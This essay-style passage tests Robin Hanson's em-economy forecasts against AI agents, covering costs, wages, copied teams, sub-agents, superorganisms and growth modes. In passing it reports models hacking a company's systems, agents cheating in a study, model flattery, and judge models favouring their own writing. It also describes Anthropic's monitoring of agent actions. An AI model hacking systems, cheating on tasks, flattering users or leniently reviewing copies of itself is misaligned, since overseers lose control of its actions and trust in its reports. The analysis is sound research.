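An em of a genius needs no more hardware than an em of anyone else, but a more capable language model usually needs more computation. By Zhu's estimates, a model one standard deviation more able costs between 1.5 and 2.7 times as much per token. The forecast that extra pay for ability would disappear therefore does not carry over to language models.

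AI is nevertheless cheap compared with people. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated on its blog that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they complete half the time, and that this share had not grown as the tasks got longer. For a job that a person would do for $40, the AI would cost $1.20, or $2.40 allowing two attempts for each success. Paying a person to check which attempt worked could easily cost more than the AI does.

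### How close prices are to cost

Hanson reasons that competition among copies keeps prices near the cost of running a copy, whatever that cost is. Falling prices would therefore be only weak support for his reasoning if they just reflected better technology.

Open-weight models come closest to his free-entry case, because any company with chips can run the published weights. Gundlach and colleagues expect such models to sell for little more than the cost of the chips. They therefore used the price trend for open models to measure falling costs, and treated any faster decline among closed models as a sign of shrinking profit margins. Closed-model prices did fall slightly faster. Better algorithms accounted for most of the overall decline, cutting prices about threefold a year, not counting the effect of cheaper hardware.

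In Hanson's model, wages fall only as fast as computer prices, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. He allowed for better software by letting the human advantage shrink over time, but left this out of his main forecast. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen much faster than he assumed, mainly because of better software.

Keeping weights private protects a developer from competition only briefly. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (May 2026). A developer can set its own price for abilities that nobody else offers, but within months its customers can switch to an open model that many companies can sell.

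Developers still have to pay for training from what they earn in that short window. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that the profit on running models has to cover experiments and training, and sees "strong headwinds" to making money by selling tokens. This is the training term in Hanson's formula, and it is a much bigger problem for language models than it would be for ems, because an em's owner can spread the cost of one training over a career of perhaps centuries, while a model is out of date in months.

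Outsiders can't measure the remaining margin well. List prices are public, but discounts to large customers mostly are not, and neither are the sellers' costs.

The premise about chips is the most doubtful. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Memory alone had reached nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Zhu's index stopped falling between January and July 2026, as it would in a shortage. But the index falls in steps when cheap new models appear, so the pause may only mean that few appeared. Any shortage may also be temporary. An October 2026 article by Epoch AI argued that planned construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

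As far as anyone can check this early, Hanson's price claim has held for the reason he gave. Competition among sellers of copyable work has driven the price of any fixed level of ability down with the running cost, to a small fraction of human pay. It is unclear whether the newest models will also sell near cost, because sellers keep their margins private and chips are scarce.

### Why human pay might hold up

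A low price for AI work lowers human pay only if the AI can do what the person does. Most jobs combine many tasks, and people may keep the ones that limit how fast the whole job gets done. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours and AI agents learn to do nine hours of that work for almost nothing. The client still needs the lawyer for the tenth hour, so each lawyer can finish ten contracts in the time one used to take. If the lower price leads clients to order more than ten times as many contracts, lawyers become scarcer and their pay rises. If clients order only twice as many, most lawyers have to find other work.

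In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to the whole economy. As machines take over more tasks, growth comes to depend on the essential tasks that remain hard to improve, and a large share of spending can go to the people who do them.

The protection lasts only while agents can't do the tenth hour. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate increasingly complex ones. Wages rise at first. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, wages collapse as machines approach it, or even earlier. If enough more complex tasks always remain, wages can keep rising indefinitely. Hanson's 2001 model gave the same result with job types ranked by humans' advantage over machines instead of by complexity. Neither model shows which case is real, since that depends on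 which tasks people do and how hard those tasks are for machines.

Comparative advantage is a different argument. Even if AI were better at everything, a chip used for one job could not do another at the same time, so employers would profit most by using chips where they add the most value and leaving other work to people. This is correct, and it is why the person in the scarce-chips row of the table still earns $40. But her pay depends on chips remaining scarce. Once an extra chip costs $0.50 an hour, no employer will pay a person more than $0.50 for what the chip can do in an hour, so she will have a job but won't earn enough to live on.

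Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. As computing power expands, machines take over all the work that growth depends on. People may keep some of the rest, but their pay approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace them. That could still be a good wage for work that takes a machine enormous amounts of computation.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* says that in the near term, AI copies might multiply faster than factories and equipment, leaving each worker, human or AI, with less to work with. Better technology might offset this for a while. In the long run, land and energy are fixed, and the article calls it "highly plausible" that human wages end up too low to live on.

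These arguments don't settle how well people would live. Caplan, restating on Econlib a conversation with Hanson, wrote that wages for humans and robots alike would fall to subsistence, but humans would still consume far more than that. Property would make up the difference, so the forecast is much worse for people who own none.

### What has happened to human work

AI has started to replace people in particular tasks. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, published in August 2026 by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. This is the kind of substitution Hanson described, but the survey relies on people's memory of what they delegated, and a coworker who loses one task may well take on another.

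Evidence that people are losing jobs is much weaker, and the most discussed finding concerns young workers. In an August 2026 update of a Stanford study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

The gap would fit the lawyer example, because beginners do much of the routine work that agents learn first, while their seniors keep the tenth hour. The cause of the gap is disputed. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and many exposed jobs are in that industry. A comparison between occupations can't easily separate that slump from the effect of AI. If AI is the cause, the gap should keep widening as agents improve, even when hiring recovers elsewhere.

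Even if AI caused the entire gap, the gap would be a change in who gets hired, and Hanson's claim is about pay. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Tawil (2026) describes three views of what comes next, in which AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create entirely new ones. Tawil allows that all three might happen at once. In Hanson's model, machines take over jobs gradually and the hollowing out comes last, but he noted that he had not considered new kinds of jobs.

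Hanson predicted in 1994 that janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers' because early software workers would lack ordinary bodies. The prediction has held so far, and for the reason he gave. AI agents already compete with programmers for tasks that take hours, but they barely compete with janitors.

The claim that human wages will fall to the running cost of a copy is "not yet testable" because we don't yet have software that can replace people in most jobs, or enough chips to run it at that scale. But one trade could be enough to test it. Hanson's original argument was about contract law, and it should apply to any trade where agents can do nearly all the work and chips are plentiful. If human pay in such a trade stayed high for years, and customers weren't paying specifically for a human, that would count against his argument.

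## Selection, copied teams and short-lived copies

Because copying would be cheap, Hanson expected em owners to copy a tiny minority of people, to make most copies for one short task each, and to copy whole groups of colleagues at once.

### Which originals get copied

According to the book's *Introduction*, most ems are copies of "the thousand humans best suited for em jobs", who are as exceptional as Olympic medalists or heads of state. In a talk, Hanson put the number at a "few hundred". Either way, a population of many billions would mean clans of millions or more. Hanson told Fitch that a few suppliers already dominate most industries, and that copying would bring the same pattern to labor.

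He also described who would be chosen first. A company that had spent billions on emulation would look for occupations with many paying customers, such as software engineering and law. Chief executives are productive too, but the demand for them is small. The first originals would also have to accept a scan that destroys the brain. Owners would soon switch to younger people, who adapt more easily to a new world.

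AI agents did go into software engineering first. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which software engineering accounts for close to half of agents' tool actions, with customer service, sales and finance far behind. The article attributes this lead to developers having been the first to build and use agents at scale, so they were largely making tools for themselves. Hanson's choice of occupation therefore "held for a different reason". Law, his other example, is not among the leading categories.

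The forecast that a few originals would supply most copyable work also "held for a different reason". With ems, owners would pick the best of billions of existing people, so the number of clans would depend on how many people come close to the best in each job. Most agents run on models from a small number of developers because a developer has to pay to train each model, and the training cost per copy falls as more copies run. The number of widely used models depends on how many organizations can afford the training.

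Selection still matters during training. Hanson expected owners to want little variation among workers but a lot among trainees, because they would copy only the best trainee. If 100 trainees vary in ability along a normal curve, the best will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so doubling the spread doubles the gain from choosing the best. Shulman proposed trying different teaching methods on thousands of copies of one em, using the most successful copies as templates for the next generation, and deleting the rest to free their hardware. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did much the same with language models, trying many repairs for each fault and keeping the best. Shulman's claim that copying and deletion would make this kind of experiment practical has held.

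Hanson accepted that selection might make workers more obedient, though less than Caplan feared. He compared it to domestication, in which animals that tolerate human control do best around humans. He told Fitch that large organizations already reward people who are good at guessing what their superiors want. In his chapter summaries, he adds that ems will flatter their bosses more and criticize them less. Language models flatter users often enough that developers treat it as a standard fault, but the cause seems to be different. Later training reduced flattery in the model that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied, so the model probably learned much of it from human writing.

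### Clans as units of trust and training

In Hanson's forecast, a clan negotiates its members' wages, finances them and buys things for them. It is legally liable for what they do, so it regulates their behavior to protect its reputation. Members can get advice based on the lives of millions of people almost exactly like them. They trust one another more than family members do, and the clan tries to keep them from competing or arguing with each other.

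Hanson's forecast about training held up for the reason he gave. He expected one em to go through childhood and job training, and many copies to benefit. Similarly, a developer trains one set of weights, and every copy starts with the resulting skills.

The rest is "not yet testable", because testing it would require copies that own property and have a stake in their clan's success. An agent can't pay damages, so its behavior is a problem for the company that runs it. Copies of a model don't form a common side either. Two rival companies can use the same model to draft opposing versions of a contract, and each copy will work for the company instructing it.

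Companies do the supervision that Hanson expected clans to do. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic screens every action before the agent carries it out. That month it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews what agents have already done, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

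Hanson also worried about nepotism. He thought clan members would favor each other so much that ems would need strict rules against it and would have to rely less on the judgment of experts. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), a study of self-recognition in language models, cites research that found that models used as judges recognize and favor their own writing. Loyalty is an unlikely explanation, since a model gains nothing when its own text wins. It may rate highly the kind of text it would have written. In this narrow setting, the nepotism forecast "held for a different reason", and a copy that reviews another copy's work is likely to be lenient.

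### Spurs and sub-agents

In one of Hanson's talks, an em plumber remembers working only two hours a day for twenty years. Every day, when the plumber is rested and ready, someone makes a thousand copies, and each does a two-hour job. Only one of them continues to the next day. Work takes up about 99% of the copies' combined time, but the one that continues remembers mostly leisure.

Most of the saving from using spurs comes from avoiding rest. An em that works 12 hours out of 24 uses two hours of computing for every hour of work, and an em that works eight hours uses three. A spur works the whole time it exists. These ratios match Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Whatever a spur learns disappears when it ends, so spurs suit tasks that aren't worth remembering. Hanson expected many of these tasks to take about an hour of the em's own time.

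Hanson thought ems would get used to this. He compared a spur to a party guest who has taken a drug that will erase her memory of the evening. Near the end she could tell herself that she is about to die, or that she will be the same person tomorrow with a gap in her memory. He expected ems to take the second view, whether or not it is philosophically correct, because it would help them get along in a competitive world.

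Programs that run AI agents often let one agent start others, known as sub-agents. The main agent writes a short brief, and the sub-agent works with only that brief and its tools, then returns a summary and ends. The main agent adds the summary to its record and continues.

Agents don't get tired, so sub-agents save money in a different way, by shortening the record the model reprocesses at every step. If each step adds k tokens, the model processes k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps. At 1,000 tokens a step, one agent working for 100 steps processes 5.05 million tokens. Ten sub-agents working for ten steps each process 55,000 apiece, or 550,000 in total. The actual saving is smaller, because the main agent has to write ten briefs and read ten summaries, and sellers usually charge less for text the model has recently processed.

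Ending a sub-agent also loses less than ending an em. An em that keeps going learns from its work, so its owner has to decide whether it should remember a task. An agent's only new knowledge is in its record, and the operator can choose which parts of that text to keep after the agent ends. In this sense, nearly every agent is a spur, a copy that ends after a short task. Hanson's forecast that most copies at any moment would be short-lived has therefore held, but for a different reason.

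His estimate of an hour per task is harder to score, because an agent can do far more or far less in an hour than a person can. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its longest-running sessions, the time it worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. That is close to an hour of clock time, but it is still rising, and Anthropic thinks its models could already work on their own for longer than they do. A spur, by contrast, eventually gets tired, which limits how long it is worth running.

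Short lives also make it hard to count agents. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents lasted 45 minutes, the company would start almost a million a day. The 30,000 is best understood as a measure of how much work is going on at once. It is tiny next to the many billions of ems in Hanson's forecast, though it covers only one company's main internal platform and leaves out the agents that customers run.

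Hanson also expected spurs to keep secrets. A copy of a president could explain a decision to a copy of a skeptical citizen inside a sealed "safe", which would release only one bit of information: whether the citizen's copy was convinced. Both copies would then end, so the secret would go no further. An AI agent could do the same with a company's confidential files, but only if nobody kept its transcript. A developer might want to keep it for monitoring like Anthropic's, because reviewers can't check deleted transcripts.

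### Why owners would copy whole teams

If someone talks to a spur, a short-lived copy, and later meets the copy that continued, that copy won't remember the conversation. Hanson proposed copying whole teams, whose members work together and then end or retire together, so nobody outside the team is left with memories that a colleague lacks. In markets that need many copies of the same kind of worker, he expected teams to almost never split up and their members to socialize mostly with each other.

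Agent operators can copy teams easily. A team consists of a model, instructions that divide the work, and some shared files, so an operator can start the same arrangement as often as needed. Chen and colleagues assigned five agents to each of ten faults, in effect running ten copies of one team, because a setup that works for one fault can be reused for another. The claim that owners would copy whole teams held, but not because friendships needed protecting.

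This reason was available for ems too, even the robot-like ones that Caplan expected.

### Copies that give up their lives for the group

Shulman took these ideas much further in his superorganism argument. Owners could test one copy at length, including in staged situations, to learn where its loyalties lay. They could then make any number of copies from the same saved state and delete each one before experience changed its values. Copies with the same lasting aims could cooperate without courts or contracts, for example by agreeing not to multiply so fast that they drove down their own wages. When most ems earn barely enough to exist, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would come to make up most of the population unless something like a world government prevented it.

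Shulman's first premise is that copies will accept deletion. He cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third leaned toward the view that she survives, and slightly fewer thought she dies. Other ems might value something more than their own survival, like a soldier willing to die for her country. Even an em that cared only about its own future copies would care about them all equally, so it would want them to care about one another.

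Mass deletion of short-lived copies has happened, as Shulman expected, but AI agents don't have to be persuaded to accept it. The software that runs them ends them when the task is finished, without the operator asking for their agreement. The claim therefore "held for a different reason". Whether copies that could refuse would still accept deletion is "not yet testable".

Shulman was also right that restarting copies from a saved state keeps their values from drifting, since every new agent starts from the same weights, whatever earlier copies did. His confidence in testing looks less justified. Every copy of Dubiński and colleagues' model had the same weights, but an owner who had tested one copy with the standard questions would have misjudged any copy given a coding prompt.

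The next premise is that copies with the same values will cooperate. Hanson replied that creatures with perfectly matching values can still coordinate badly. One of his readers argued in the comments that cooperation depends on which values the copies share. If they all believe that the individual comes first, sharing that belief won't make them a superorganism.

Economists use public goods games to study this problem. Suppose four players each have $10 and can put any of it into a common pot. The organizer multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. A player who puts in a dollar gets back only 40 cents of it, so each player does better by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $16. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with $22 and the others with $12. If nobody contributes,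 everyone keeps $10.

People usually start such games by contributing a fair amount and give less in later rounds, though they can keep contributions up by paying to punish players who hold back. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, become free riders in these games. Four copies of a model, each trying to maximize its own money, would have identical values and still end up with $10 each.

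Copies do have one special reason to cooperate. If each knew that the others would choose exactly as it did, cooperating would bring $16 rather than $10. Agents can rarely be sure of this, because they usually see different records and models generate their words partly at random.

Copies that have a common task can work together well. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine parallel agents worked on an open-ended AI safety research problem and shared findings in a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they recovered 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people working a 40-hour week, and used roughly $18,000 of computing. Those totals don't show how much the sharing helped, but the agents did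 useful work together without a contract. Shulman's claim about cooperation held on this small scale, though for a different reason. The agents' common aim came from their instructions, which agents running on different models could also have followed.

Agents also do things that their developers never authorized. In early September 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of the startup Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Models can hack systems without being loyal to a group, so the incident is not evidence for superorganisms.

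Hanson's main objection concerned scale. The parts of a body share aims closely, members of a team less so, and people in a nation much less. Shulman's strongest example was a war in which one side could destroy the other but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Self-interested people would see this as a disaster, while a superorganism could replace its losses. Hanson agreed that coordination can be very valuable in war but doubted that it requires shared values. He thought ordinary property rights and contracts would provide most of the peacetime benefits. For example, an em could agree before being copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

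He also argued that superorganisms would be bad at innovation. If copies adapt to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind, and a generalist copy may be worse at each job than a specialist. This is less of a problem for agents, because they can exchange what they learn as text, as Anthropic's nine agents did, though they can share only what they are able to write down.

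The conclusion that superorganisms would take over is "not yet testable" because it depends on copies living on their own earnings and multiplying when they do well. Currently, companies keep the earnings and decide how many copies to run.

### The same mistakes

A team of copies can have trouble even when its members cooperate. In an example from the book, as Fitch summarizes it, a divorce between two ems might make every other copy of that couple tense, since it would be evidence about their own marriages. Similarly, a fault in one copy of a model is a reason to suspect that the others have it too.

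Suppose a company gives several copies of an agent the same question and takes the majority answer. Each copy is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, adding copies quickly makes the answer more reliable. But if half of each copy's errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong, the majority will be wrong at least 5% of the time, no matter how many copies vote.

| Agents voting | Independent mistakes | Half of mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
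|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 10% |

Copies seem to share tendencies. Peng and colleagues' digital twins gave more uniform answers than the people they imitated, and most of the agents that cheated in Chen and colleagues' study used the same trick. But cheating was rare, and neither study measured how often copies make the same mistake on ordinary work.

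Hanson expected em teams to combine people with different sources of information and ways of thinking. Chen and colleagues' research teams and the nine agents at Anthropic each ran on a single company's models, so the forecast failed in these cases. Adding models from other companies would probably reduce shared mistakes more than adding copies, since the table shows that extra copies help little once mistakes overlap. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so all the models would probably still share some mistakes.

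## How fast the economy was expected to grow

Hanson's em economy doubles every few weeks. He took that figure from the long history of world output, so it doesn't depend on ems or any other particular technology. His second argument for very fast growth is based on how quickly factories could build more factories if machines did the work.

### Three growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until December 2000), Hanson tried to describe two million years of world output with a few periods of steady growth, which he called growth modes. Within a mode, output doubles at regular intervals.

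Nobody recorded output for most of that time. Hanson relied mainly on figures that the economic historian Brad DeLong had derived from population estimates. Nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until a couple of centuries ago, so output was roughly population times a subsistence income.

Hanson first fitted the data by adding the modes together. He then tried a formula in which a new mode can either replace the old one or depend on it:

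output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one. If a is 1, total output is the sum of the two. If a is large, total output stays close to that of the larger mode, so the economy switches sharply. If a is near 0, each mode depends on the other and the switch takes a very long time. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson thought this made sense, because farmers and foragers competed for land and labor, while farming and industry improved each other.

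| Growth mode | Doubling time, modes added | Doubling time, combined formula | Doublings of output (combined formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

The simple sum also needed an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson found this mode hard to interpret and preferred the combined formula, in which the world economy is still partway through a slow change to industry, which is why output has been doubling about every 15 years instead of every 6.3.

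### Projecting a third jump

Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. If a third jump were of similar size, a doubling time of 15 years would shrink to between three months (15 years divided by 60) and three weeks (15 years divided by 250). After a year, the economy would be 16 times larger at the slower rate and about 100,000 times larger at the faster one.

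Hanson usually gave shorter times. In IEEE Spectrum he wrote that a jump of 60 to 250 times would bring the doubling time down to "a week to a month". That doesn't follow from the 15 years he started with, but it is close to the 9 to 38 days that follow from 6.3 years. The 2000 paper also starts from 6.3 years and gets 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, depending on which past jump the next one resembles. The same calculation with the simple sum gives anything from 18 days to four years. So the forecast of "weeks" depends on a choice between two curves that fit the past almost equally well.

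To estimate when the jump would come, Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for about as many doublings as earlier modes had. The combined formula gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which had already passed. He got 2072 by comparing industry with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about 16 times in 550 million years. A different way of counting gave 2067, 2075 or 2120.

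Hanson also checked what each curve would have forecast from data up to 1900. The simple sum gave 35-fold growth in output during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The combined formula gave only 22-fold because it put the transition to industry about forty years too late, though its doubling time for industry was almost exactly right. He concluded that such models predict growth rates better than dates.

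Hanson's forecast became less confident between drafts. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes the final version as "could see", and in the abstract for that version Hanson wrote only that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode. The forecast should be judged by the weaker wording.

### Factories that build factories

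In his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson starts by noting that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The economy can't grow that fast because extra machines are of little use without workers, who take decades to raise and train. Growth today therefore has to come mainly from innovation.

If machines could replace almost all workers, capital could grow without waiting for people. Economists describe this with what they call an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital:

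Y = A × K

growth rate = s × A − d

A is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year, s is the share of output that owners reinvest, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose capital produces its own value every six months, so that A is 2. If owners reinvest half the output and a tenth of the capital wears out each year, the economy grows at a rate of sA − d, or 0.9 a year, and doubles in about nine months. Hanson thought it plausible that a real economy of this kind could double every month or so.

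A single factory's doubling time is a poor guide to a whole economy's, because doubling the number of factories also means doubling the steel, electricity and mines behind them. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) estimates how long that would take, using US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others. It assumes that robots costing about $30,000 each, plus computing, replace every worker, and that no other technology improves. An economy that reinvested everything and concentrated on machinery, metals and other heavy industry would double in about a year. If people consumed a moderate share of the output, doubling would take around two years. Worse ores and slow construction don't change these estimates much, but the present US economy would need several years to shift toward heavy industry.

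Readers of that analysis raised two objections that Hanson's version also faces. One was that chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they would hold back everything else. The author answered that chips are a small part of the capital required, but had not studied the question in detail. The other was that it's unclear who would buy the output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Factories can keep expanding to supply other factories, but only if their owners want expansion more than consumption.

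Other estimates are similar. *The industrial explosion*, a report by the research group Forethought, tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in number on the order of once a year with current physical technology. In Hanson's 2001 model of machine intelligence, economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, which doubles the economy every 18 months. A reader commenting on *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimated that a machine shop could copy itself in about a year, or in about five weeks if everything in the shop were five times smaller, because most industrial processes run faster at small scale.

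With today's production methods, full automation might make growth ten or fifteen times faster. Reaching Hanson's doubling time of weeks or months would also take much better technology. Both of his arguments suggest that growth could speed up enormously, but the factory argument doesn't confirm the figure he got from history.

### Two jumps and bad data

The projection from history rests on two past jumps in the growth rate, one by a factor of about 60 and the other by about 250, and those two figures are the ends of its range. Two cases can't show how much such jumps vary. The larger figure is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on an average growth rate over a very long period. In Hanson's account, the human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over two million years of foraging, which is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. The calculation would give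 the same answer if the population had stood still for most of that time and grown in a few bursts.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel mainly tested a rival idea, that growth has sped up smoothly in proportion to the size of the economy, but both ideas rely on much of the same evidence. As far as he could tell, one widely used set of population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that the data fit a one-time acceleration around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a long-running trend, and so give less reason to expect another acceleration.

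The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that bad data hurt Hanson's version too. Three separate modes have more adjustable numbers than a smooth curve, so they ought to fit better, and they fit the period since 1500 badly. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0:

1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20, and more than 20 for the unfinished one

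Read from left to right, the entries look more like steady acceleration than a jump from one fixed rate to another. But the last few don't fit a pattern of ever-faster growth either.

In 2020, David Roodman fitted a smooth curve for Open Philanthropy to economic output since 10,000 BC. In his model the growth rate equals s × Y^B, where Y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The curve fits well, but it reaches infinite output in a finite time, with a median date of 2047. Roodman treated this as a sign of instability, not a literal forecast. His model also fits poorly the events that Hanson's modes are meant to explain. It gave low odds to output being as high as it was in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and to growth being as slow as it has been since 1990.

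In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman added that Hanson never said how far output should be expected to stray from his curve, which is needed to compare his fit properly with another. He also pointed out that preferring Hanson's modes to a smooth curve doesn't make the forecast less extreme. If each mode is about a hundred times faster than the last, a mode in which the economy doubles every two weeks would be followed by one in which it doubles about every three hours, and the pattern could continue.

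Growth has sped up hugely at least once, and nobody living before then had reason to expect it. That is a good reason to take the possibility of another acceleration seriously, but it gives almost no information about how large the acceleration would be.

### A window that grew

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Hanson restated his forecast on his blog. If past trends continue, he wrote, the world economy will probably enter a transition lasting roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries. Afterward, the economy might double every few months or faster. He thought AI was the most likely cause, perhaps as ems or in stranger forms.

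Hanson's earlier forecasts were bolder. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a 1998 message to a mailing list, he allowed about 50 years for faster growth to begin. His 2006 essay *Next Really Big Enormous Thing* gave about seventy years and a new doubling time of 7 to 16 days. By 2023 he had extended the window to centuries and the doubling time to months. The window didn't widen steadily, since he had already suggested a century and a half in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). It is odd that his window was widest just as software was becoming able to do more human work.

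### Output and investment since 2000

One part of the theory, the claim that growth was already on its way to a 6.3-year doubling time, has failed. In the combined formula that Hanson preferred, industry's share of growth keeps rising, so the world economy should have been speeding up for decades. With the paper's May 2000 estimates, the formula implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years by 2020 and a 2.7-fold rise in output between 2000 and 2019. By Roodman's figures, output only doubled.

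Recent American figures show a boom, though an ordinary one by the standards of this theory.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| US output, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 16.5 years |
| US output per hour worked, 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| US output per hour worked, since late 2019 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| US investment in information-processing equipment, third quarter of 2026 | 37.4% | 2.2 years |
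| Hanson's projected economy | 16-fold to 100,000-fold | 3 months to 3 weeks |

The output figure is a revised estimate from Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The world economy in Hanson's 2001 model also grows at 4.3% without intelligent machines, but this is a coincidence. Quarterly figures vary a lot. For example, US growth was only 0.2% at the end of 2025.

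Most of AI's visible effect so far comes from building it. Business investment grew at a 12.7% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, by the first estimate (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). But data centers squeezed out home building, and imports of chips surged (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output, so a company that fills a data center with foreign equipment adds much less to output than it spends. Some economists quoted by ColoradoBiz therefore think people overstate AI's contribution. A year earlier, consumer spending had contributed more to a strong quarter than AI investment had (Axios, *GDP report is a much-needed vote of confidence for the economy*, 2025).

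Growth from using AI would matter more for Hanson's argument. By August 2025, 55% of Americans and 37% of workers had tried generative AI tools, according to Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*. But trying a chatbot is very different from doing a whole job with it, and the effect on productivity is hard to see. Output per hour has grown 0.7 points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That period began three years before ChatGPT and includes a pandemic, so AI can't explain all of the difference. Workers' share of output also fell to 53%, the lowest since records began in 1947. This fits Hanson's expectation that income will shift from workers to the owners of capital, but many other things can lower that share.

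### What economists and AI researchers expect

Growth forecasts for the coming decades differ widely, and the available data can't show which is right. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. According to the 2026 factory calculation, this amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen, because nothing in standard economics keeps growth slow once machines can do all the work. That seems right, so the disagreement is about what the technology will be able to do rather than about economics.

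In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated how long it would be until growth stayed above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years and Erdil's was about 35. Both expected most of the gain to come from AI doing ordinary work across the economy rather than from a few brilliant automated scientists. Erdil was more pessimistic because models were improving much faster at mathematics than at carrying out a simple plan when circumstances change. That reason has since weakened for software, where agents have completed tasks that take a person many hours, but not for physical work. Even Barnett was only 70 to 80% sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would push growth above 30% a year.

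### Early signs

According to Hanson, a new growth mode exists long before it shows up in total output. It would look like a small part of the economy that keeps growing at the new mode's rate while the rest grows at the old one. In Christiano's example of a slower takeoff, an automated sector that doubles every one to two years adds about five points to annual growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy.

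The factory argument needs machines that can do physical work, so robot production is one place to look for evidence of it. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace they would make a million a year in 2028 and a billion in 2033. That is faster than the sector in Christiano's example, but people still build these robots, and the world's total stock of robots took six years to double most recently. A real sign of the growth the argument describes would be robots doing most of the work of making more robots, which hasn't happened.

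Fast growth in one sector is also weak evidence, by itself, that the whole economy will grow as fast. Hanson noted that many things grow much faster than the economy for a while, then slow down as they become a larger part of it. When he wrote, computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades, and the whole economy had not sped up to match.

Total output would give very little warning of the transition. In Hanson's illustration, which begins in 2041, the growth rate rises by only 6% in the first year, for example from 4% to 4.24%, which nobody could distinguish from normal ups and downs. Six years later, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

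### Scoring a forecast that spans centuries

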